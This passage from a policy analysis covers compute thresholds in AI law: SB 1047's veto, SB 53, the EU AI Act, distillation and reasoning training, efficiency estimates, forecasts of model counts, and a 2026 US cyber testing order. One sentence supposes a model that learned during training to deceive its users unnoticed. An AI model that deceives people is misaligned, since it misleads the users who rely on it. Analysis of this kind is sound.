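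Mowshowitz asked whether a lower threshold, or none at all, would have made Newsom more likely to sign, and answered "Of course not". Weeks earlier Newsom had warned publicly that the bill could have a chilling effect, and a bill that covered small companies would have affected more of them. Mowshowitz thought the real reason for the veto was concern for the industry, lobbying, or Newsom's presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in the state believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for not being comprehensive enough. Nancy Pelosi, who welcomed the veto, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", whom a broader bill would have regulated.

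The test works well against the complaint about small models, but it can't settle whether Newsom meant the complaint about uses, because a lower threshold would still have regulated models rather than uses. His record suggests he did mean it. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen AI bills, several of which governed particular uses, such as political advertisements, replicas of performers and messages to patients.

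Mowshowitz argued against that preference at length. He wrote that a general model can be put to any use once it is public, and that nobody can enforce a list of forbidden uses against people who have downloaded the weights. He also expected the list to keep growing and to burden ordinary businesses. Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of compute thresholds, feared the same outcome. He cited a rule, which followed from one of Newsom's own orders, that companies seeking state contracts must document all their uses of generative AI.

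### The working group on thresholds

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to help California find a better approach. Li had called the bill's threshold arbitrary in August, Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was a dean at Berkeley. Rishi Bommasani, one of the group's two lead writers, had doubted in 2023 that any criterion fixed in advance could identify risky models. The group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues 2025) in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and published the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill.

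They compared four kinds of threshold, each with a precedent in another field:

| Kind | Example for AI | Precedent | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Small firms with up to 10 workers skip some injury records | Before training |
| Cost | Training compute | Air-pollution permits for plants emitting 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A limit on lead in children's products | After training |
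| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million users | After release |

Their basic advice was to choose the kind of threshold that matches the rule's purpose, which could mean head count for protecting start-ups or test results for preventing misuse. They gave three practical considerations that may push a legislature towards a stand-in: how early anyone can know the figure, how easily people can agree on it, and whether outsiders can check it. Timing also limits the duties a law can impose, because a government can hardly require careful handling of training data from a company that learns it is covered only after release. On outside checks, they cited an AI rule in New York as a warning that a law may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

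Developers can estimate training compute before they release a model, and outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to check it. But Bommasani and colleagues concluded that it "should not be used alone". Besides the familiar objection about better algorithms, they noted that text models, image models and others need very different amounts of compute, and that it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Since the veto, developers had also been spending more computation when a model answers, which the training total doesn't include, and distillation and synthetic data had made the total harder to calculate. The group wrote that if governments use compute thresholds at all, they may work best as an initial filter that identifies, with little effort, the developers worth a closer look.

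That is almost exactly Heim and Koessler's position, and the group cites both them and Hooker in support of it. Some public commenters called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but every comment on the subject accepted that they have serious flaws. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of compute-only thresholds. It also asked lawmakers to allow the metric itself to be replaced, as well as the number, and cited the EU's AI Act as a model. The Act lets officials consider factors other than compute, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the threshold.

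The group answered Newsom's question by combining his two options, using compute to identify models and risk assessments to decide what to do about them. It also supplied some of the evidence he had wanted. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. This evidence came from tests of what models can do, and none of it showed that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP.

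### Regulating the company

The group also had doubts about developer-level thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build a highly influential model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also small by head count, while a size test would cover very large companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

Three weeks later the Carnegie Endowment published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which nevertheless argued that the law should apply based on features of the developer rather than of its models. Ball wrote it with Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, before joining the White House science office. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on developing broadly capable AI models, or plans to spend that much in the current year. Unlike the head-count tests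 that the working group had criticised, this clause would exclude a bank with 200,000 employees and a small AI budget.

They argue in part that training compute is becoming harder to define. They ask whether the total should include the computation that produces synthetic data, or the extra work when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when its training ends. If a covered model discovers a better design, it is also unclear whether the law covers a successor that uses that design and takes little compute to train. They think these questions have so many possible answers that two states could write the same number into law and still disagree about which models it covers. Companies also have a reason to prefer narrow answers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that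 excluding repeated computation and discarded branches of training would let developers leave a substantial part of their work uncounted.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a skilled autonomous agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains such information. Each could pass a test alone, but using them together would be dangerous. A rule that applies to companies can cover all of these dangers. It also avoids the need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, since officials can require a company to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found.

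They rejected both alternatives that Newsom seemed to prefer, rules triggered by dangerous abilities and rules about uses. If finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Rules about uses reach too many people. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late for a model that learned during training to deceive people, since its users are unlikely to notice.

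They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. A regulator can examine a drug as a product, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous through something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. The comparison with banks seems right for a model that runs on the developer's own servers and changes from month to month. An openly released model is more like the pill, because the developer can't alter copies people have already downloaded.

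The proposal drops claim 1 as a basis for the trigger, since it doesn't need training compute to track capability, and claim 3, since nobody has to count operations. It keeps claim 2, that the most capable systems bring special dangers, and relies mainly on claim 4, that duties should fall on the few developers who can afford to work at the frontier. It still assumes that the companies that spend the most will have the most capable systems, which is a form of claim 1.

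At Clark's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations cost between $69 million and $139 million, so a billion dollars would pay for at least seven. A company could therefore train several models above the compute threshold every year without being covered by the law. Companies could also dispute which spending counts as research on broadly capable models, much as they could dispute which operations count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan address a related worry, that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries. They point out that courts and banking regulators have long experience of such tricks, and that the handful of firms at the frontier would find it hard to hide them.

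They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to many smaller developers. They admit that a rule for the largest companies would not be enough in that case, and that they don't have "any very good answer" for the rest. They suggest making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They also describe, as a sensible intermediate step, a hybrid law that would apply to any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and regulate the company as a whole.

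### The same line in SB 53

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had nearly that form in July 2025. In its analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties also covered its other foundation models, including smaller ones, although it could explain in its safety protocol why some were harmless enough to leave out. From 2027 the state's Attorney General could change the definition of a large developer by regulation. The committee added a revenue test of $100 million a year, to spare start-ups, and compulsory outside audits from 2030.

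Lawmakers narrowed the bill again in early September to meet its opponents' concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 changes. They removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted models below the compute threshold from the main duties and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. None of the changes altered the 10^26 threshold. The Senate passed the final text 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law.

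The final text of SB 53, recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Heim and Koessler had wanted to count only the first run, at a time when later stages added about 1 percent more compute. By mid-2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan were citing estimates that later stages added 10 to 20 percent. On the higher estimate, a model whose first run took 9 × 10^25 operations ends up at about 1.1 × 10^26, so the law covers it only because later training counts.

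A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. On a plain reading, a start-up that fine-tunes another developer's large open model is not a frontier developer, because it hasn't done 10^26 operations itself. This avoids most of the trouble SB 1047's drafters had with derivative models. It is unclear from the wording whether the count includes the computing power used to generate synthetic data or to train the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled.

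A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Counting affiliates guards against companies splitting up to avoid the rules, which critics of entity-based regulation had worried about. SB 53 drops SB 1047's $100 million floor on training costs, so smaller companies will cross the compute threshold as chips get cheaper, but they will have only the lighter duties until their revenue exceeds $500 million.

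Lawmakers also required the state's Department of Technology to review all three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law covers it, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are the working group's three practical considerations, almost unchanged. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass another law to change the compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts this with Europe, where the Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself. Under SB 1047, a state agency could also have changed the compute threshold by regulation, so SB 53 is more open to the criticism that a fixed threshold goes out of date.

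### The line or the duties

The two bills differ much more in what they require than in how they select models:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53: every frontier developer | SB 53: added for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Adopt one before training | None | Publish one and follow it |
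| Release | Forbidden if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Required | Not required | Say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Top penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent | None in the main penalty clause | $1 million per violation |

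Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. Large frontier developers must send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold, which keeps part of the company-wide approach of July.

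SB 1047's final text based the penalty on the cost of the computing power used in training, while an earlier draft had used the cost of development excluding labour. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The larger change is that under SB 53 no official or court can fault a developer for releasing a model that was too risky. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, criticises the lack of any law requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A company could satisfy SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it, and since the company can be penalised for breaking its plan, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. However, publication lets outsiders compare the plans,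 and Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents the law as a way to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones that the state can enforce.

Newsom's two complaints about SB 1047 apply almost equally to SB 53. The law still doesn't cover a small, specialised model that helps people make toxins. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. The law also makes no distinction between a customer who uses a model to run a power station and one who uses it to write advertisements. Newsom signed it anyway, which is good evidence for Mowshowitz's reading that a threshold that covered more models would not have saved SB 1047. It also suggests that the duties in SB 1047 were the greater obstacle.

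The duties were not the only thing that changed, so this isn't proof. By September 2025 the working group had told Newsom that compute was acceptable as a first filter, and the companies' own tests had given him more evidence of danger. He had also promised in the veto message to find a bill he could sign. The $500 million tier may have reassured him about small companies in a way that the $100 million floor had not.

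However, Mowshowitz noted that SB 1047's chances on the betting market Polymarket fell from 46 percent to 20 percent on 17 September 2024, and that technology shares barely moved that day or on the first trading day after the veto. If investors had expected the bill's duties to do serious damage to the industry, Nvidia's share price should have risen. But a chip maker's share price is a poor measure of what safety plans and lawsuits would cost a few AI laboratories, which could have had strong reasons to fight the bill even if that cost was tiny beside Nvidia's value.

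How much the threshold needed justifying depended on the duties attached to it. SB 53 follows Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb that a crude proxy should trigger only light duties, while SB 1047 did not follow it. Under SB 1047, crossing 10^26 FLOP could expose a developer to a ban on release, so it mattered a great deal that nobody could show why danger should begin there. Nobody had found a better reason for the number by the time of SB 53, but it became easier to accept because a developer who crosses it by accident loses little, having only to publish a safety plan that the leading companies mostly had already.

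Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group still opposed SB 53 when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote its September analysis, though the committee warned that some groups might not have caught up with the latest amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had criticized SB 1047 for equating size with risk, would drop its opposition only if lawmakers amended SB 53 further. Anthropic, which had hesitantly supported SB 1047, backed SB 53.

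## How smaller training runs caught up with larger ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks how much computing developers use, published *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) three days before Newsom signed SB 53. The paper argued that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, its new flagship model, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Until then, OpenAI had used about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation than for the one before. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

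The success of smaller training runs is a problem for the first of the four claims behind a compute threshold, that more compute gives more capability. The scaling laws supported this claim only for developers who use the same methods, and methods changed quickly after 2024. Developers taught models to reason, trained small models on the output of large ones, and improved their algorithms and data.

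### Teaching a model to reason

To make a reasoning model, a developer takes a pre-trained model and gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as doing a sum or writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its working. A program marks the attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the model tends to write longer working, check it, and start again when something looks wrong.

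This uses compute both during training and when the finished model answers users. SB 53 counts the practice rounds, which are part of training. The reasoning the model writes out for each user uses inference compute, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the existing regimes, none of them imposes duties based on it.

Until about September 2024, most developers used some 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques for reasoning let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs no better than one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

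OpenAI could in theory have applied the same training to GPT-4.5 and got a better model. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because the method takes many experiments, which run slowly on a large model, and good practice problems take a while to collect. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding as "a big disaster" compared with Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier releases, its pre-training would have taken about 10^27 operations.

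The saving may be temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. In the illustration above, reasoning training would cost as much as pre-training after four months, and the next tenfold increase would raise the cost of the whole run from $40 million to $220 million. Epoch therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the prediction requires a compute figure, which companies seldom publish.

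Users can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each question. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. They add that the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure this saving, and that extra inference compute can replace training compute only within limits.

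Using more compute to improve an answer is also expensive. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, the improved one costs between ten cents and a dollar. That is too much for a free chatbot, but very little for someone who needs one good plan for an attack. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference compute into account. This is harder than measuring training compute, which a developer can total for each run, because the compute used for an answer depends on how long each user lets the model run.

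### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student can learn more from each example than from ordinary text, because the teacher can supply the probability it gave to every possible next word instead of only the word an author chose.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and similar reuse can reduce the compute needed for training by a factor of up to about ten. A student model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. They found it unclear under both Biden's order and the AI Act whether a teacher model's compute counts toward the student's total when the teacher is itself below the threshold. They proposed that regulators account for the tenfold reduction when calculating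 that total.

In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned, a lawyer at Fenwick, described how a company might use distillation to avoid the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It could train a teacher model above the threshold, never sell it in the EU, and sell only a student model trained below it. He doubted that this would work, because the AI Act also lets officials classify a model by other evidence, including benchmarks.

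Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has distilled a model. In its list of the largest models, Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The entry relies partly on Dario Amodei's statement that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training.

Distillation seems to undermine a threshold least when the teacher model is above it, because the teacher's developer has already had to report and test a model that can do what the student does. It undermines the threshold more when the teacher is just below it, or when another company builds the student by querying a public service.

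### Better algorithms and data

Much of the remaining saving in compute comes from designs that do less arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so it can be large and still take relatively little compute to train. The LessWrong post *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that a May 2025 version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. The formula 6ND then gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Kimi K2, a Chinese model without reasoning training, took about as much compute. The post estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much as either model.

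Bommasani and colleagues defined frontier models as the most capable foundation models and named eight examples from March 2025, including R1 and xAI's Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 140 times as many as training R1 took. The two models may not be equally capable, but a ranking by training compute would not have put R1 near the top.

Developers can also enlarge a model they have already trained and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos say this saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation, so at the upper end a run of 10^26 operations would take only 2.4 × 10^25. Harned reports that researchers linked six open models, each trained with well below 10^26 operations, and beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality. That test mostly predicts which answers people prefer, so it is weak evidence about dangerous skills.

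Larger training runs still produce better models, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them all within eight months, so its methods can't have changed much, and differences between the models should mostly reflect scale. He used the curve to predict GPT-4.5's scores, assuming it had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or slightly better. A developer who keeps the same method and uses more compute still gets a better model, but a legal threshold compares models that different companies made by different methods in different years.

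### Three times a year, or sixty

The speed of these improvements determines how long a fixed compute threshold stays useful. The usual estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, estimates a fall of roughly 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3 to 60 times a year.

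Part of the gap arises because MIRI is measuring catch-up, meaning how little training compute later developers need to reproduce an ability that somebody has already shown. Those developers know that it can be done, can copy published methods, and may train on the earlier model's answers, in which case part of their apparent efficiency comes from the compute used to train that model. The estimate may also be too high, because benchmark questions leak into training text over time and later models often use more inference compute, which the training total leaves out. In an online exchange about the estimate, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, still agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up progress.

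For a legal threshold, the catch-up rate is the more relevant one, because a government that fears a particular ability wants to know when many others will be able to afford it. Suppose that 10^26 operations would have bought some level of ability in October 2023, the month of Biden's order. By December 2026, 38 months later, a developer would need this much for the same level:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in December 2026 | For comparison |
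|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.1 × 10^24 | About what DeepSeek used to pre-train R1 |
| 6 times | 3.4 × 10^23 | GPT-3's training run in 2020 |
| 16 times | 1.5 × 10^22 | A twentieth of GPT-3's |
| 60 times | 2.3 × 10^20 | Nine days on one A100 chip at full speed |

The last row is very hard to believe. MIRI's rates cover about two years when developers first adopted reasoning training, a one-time change, so compounding such a rate for more than three years probably makes no sense. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to reach the 2023 level of ability falls below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

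### Which models passed 10^26

Outsiders have to estimate most training totals. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations. It marked only nine of the estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight models. It named 22 more models that it thought were below that threshold but couldn't rule out. Only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Grok 4 came later, and in July 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run.

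| Model | Estimated operations | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High-precision, from the hardware, the training time and xAI's statements |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | xAI's public statements were often vague |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably between 0.5 and 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25, or several times 10^26 | Estimates fall on both sides of the line |
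| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | No figure |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 chips and cost $490 million. If the chips used 16-bit numbers and ran at the 40 percent efficiency that Clark assumed, those hours come to about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, well over the 10^26 threshold.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute disagree. Epoch's list has it below 10^26 FLOP, but the LessWrong post's comparison with DeepSeek implies 3 to 6 × 10^26. About three months after the list, Epoch guessed in its newsletter that GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which also suggests a total above 10^26. If the lower figure is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold too, and California's law would have missed the flagship model of the state's best-known AI company in the month the governor signed it.

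The lower figure comes from benchmark scores. Epoch fits a curve to models whose compute it knows, then uses it to estimate compute from a score. When Epoch tested this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the European threshold. Because the method assumes that compute and performance are related, these entries can't be used as evidence that they are. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, where the relationship may be different.

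### How many more will pass

A regulator also needs to know how many models a threshold will cover in a few years. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with total world compute for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for 90 percent of the compute used to train released models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models from investment in the largest run, chip prices and the number of notable models released each year.

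| Forecast | Models covered | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Over 10^25 by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | Over 10^26 by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Kumar and Manning | Within ten times the largest run, per year to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |
| Epoch AI | Over 10^26 by the start of 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | Over 10^26 by 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

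Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals, while Epoch's are its conservative and aggressive scenarios. Neither forecast translates directly into a count of regulated models. Both include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, which the AI Act doesn't cover, and leave out companies that may acquire duties by heavily modifying somebody else's model.

Both forecasts came out before GPT-5 and assume that the largest runs will keep growing quickly, by a factor of 4.6 each year in Epoch's median scenario. The forecasts are probably too high if developers keep choosing smaller runs with more reasoning training, but they could still be close if Epoch is right that this choice was temporary. Only the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays nearly constant, at about 15 a year, because that cutoff rises with the largest run.

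### Lower the line or raise it

How a government should respond depends on the threshold's purpose. If the threshold marks a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, it has to fall, because developers reach that level with less compute every year. At a threefold reduction per year, a threshold set at 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 should now be about 3 × 10^24.

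If the threshold is instead meant to identify the companies at the frontier, because nobody knows what the newest models can do, it has to rise as budgets grow and more companies pass any fixed number. Biden's order set it at about five times the compute used to train GPT-4, the largest model then in use. Five times Grok 4's total would be 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

These two lines started at the same number in 2023 and are now about 800 times apart. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead of threefold, the gap is more than 7,000 times. A threshold left at 10^26 is too high for one purpose and too low for the other.

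The same evidence leads people to want opposite changes to the threshold. People worried about a fixed level of danger think DeepSeek's R1 shows that the threshold is too high, and that all 81 models forecast to exceed 10^26 FLOP would need checking. People who want to watch the frontier see R1 as a follower that others' reports had already warned about, and think 81 models are far too many for an office that wanted to study a handful closely. Epoch AI says a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Critics of compute thresholds can use both arguments, because if there are good reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, compute looks like the wrong thing to measure.

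The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", so that it will "reflect the state of the art". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower a threshold meant to mark danger, but keeping up with the state of the art suggests raising it.

Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) collects the four that give numbers. Two would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and license or monitor those above 10^25. Another would ban anything above 10^25. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban runs above 10^24 and regulate them from 10^22, which is less than GPT-3 took. Scher also wrote MIRI's estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of 60 a year. Anyone who believes efficiency improves that quickly and that the danger is extinction has good reason to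 want a very low threshold.

Governments can't keep lowering the threshold forever, however. *The Closing Window* points out that a government can monitor large clusters but not every small one, and that if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. A threshold tied to a fixed level of danger therefore works only for a limited time, and faster progress in algorithms shortens that time.

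### Who gets there first

Defenders of the threshold answer most of this with the argument Pistillo and colleagues made about cheaper training, that the most expensive models reach new abilities first. On this view, a threshold needs to identify the developers who will show everyone else what is possible, and it can still do that if others build cheaper imitations a year later.

Reasoning models fit the argument fairly well. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent one, in September 2024, and Epoch AI believes it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Someone watching the developers of the largest models would have seen the new technique before it spread.

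Compute tracks capability less closely among the leading models. Epoch AI reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly beat its rivals' best models. Three times GPT-4's estimated compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of the best models of those years fell below California's 10^26 threshold. Few used less compute than GPT-4, so most were probably above Europe's 10^25 threshold. The lower threshold therefore separated the leading models from the rest better than the higher one did.

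The reply also works only if enough time passes between the first model and the models that imitate it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimated that abilities which appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That may be enough time to patch software against a new kind of attack, but not to develop and stockpile a new vaccine.

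A company's total spending on research computing may be a better predictor of which company reaches a given capability first. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments rather than for the final training runs that laws count or for answering users. Its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion that year to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks that GPT-5, the better model, probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, even though its final training run was smaller. This spending is measured for a whole company rather than a single model, which is an argument for a company-based trigger like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

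## The argument over 10^25 in 2026

In 2024, supporters of AI regulation mostly defended compute thresholds, and opponents mostly attacked them. By the end of 2026, a leading critic of regulation was citing training compute to argue that many models were too weak to need regulating, while Anthropic, which supported regulation, was warning that training compute was a poor guide to how capable a model was.

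### A federal line set in secret

President Trump signed his own order on testing advanced models on 2 June 2026, sixteen months after he revoked Biden's. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former "AI czar", and other technology leaders. The earlier draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release, but the signed order allows up to 30.

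The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no FLOP figure. Trump gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can choose to ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access before other trusted partners get it. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

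This is a capability threshold, the kind Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred. It covers only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping with pathogens would not qualify. Officials also need a model to test, although a developer can bring them one still under development.

Dean Ball, who had left the White House by then, bet that officials were classifying the process to hide that they couldn't agree on a threshold "better than 10^26 flop". This was a jibe, and nobody without a security clearance can check it. His more serious complaint was that most people at AI laboratories have no clearance either, so researchers might not know whether the model they were training was covered. Ball had long criticised compute thresholds, but his complaint shows an advantage they have over a secret test, since a developer can compare a compute threshold with its own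 plans before it buys any chips.

Samuel Hammond, who had welcomed the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, supported Trump's order too, but wanted a civilian agency to run the tests. He suggested that the NSA keep its questions secret and let anyone submit a model to be scored. Developers would learn how a model scored only after training it.

Sacks told journalists that the order was meant for models that represent a large step up in cyber ability, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and not for minor updates such as the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The order's text contains no such limit. If officials follow his reading, the threshold will rise with each new leading model, and a later model that only equals Mythos might not be reviewed.

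### Whom a FLOP standard protects

Also in June, Joshua Achiam, a researcher who left OpenAI that summer, criticized AI safety advocates for choosing a standard based on FLOP. Yo Shavit, who has also worked at OpenAI, defended the threshold, saying it protects smaller models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* had made Shavit's case in 2024, a few weeks after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, calling compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. Suppose a law covers any model that can help a novice make a pathogen. A university that trains a small model then has to test it to find out whether the law applies. If the law instead covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the university knows its model is exempt without testing it.

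So a compute threshold can be useful even to someone who thinks compute is a bad measure of danger, as long as nearly all the models it exempts are harmless. That was a safer assumption in 2023 than in 2026, when developers were getting much more capability from each operation. Shavit's defence is stronger if something other than FLOP exempts small developers, because a government can then lower the compute threshold without regulating them.

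### Anthropic's lower line

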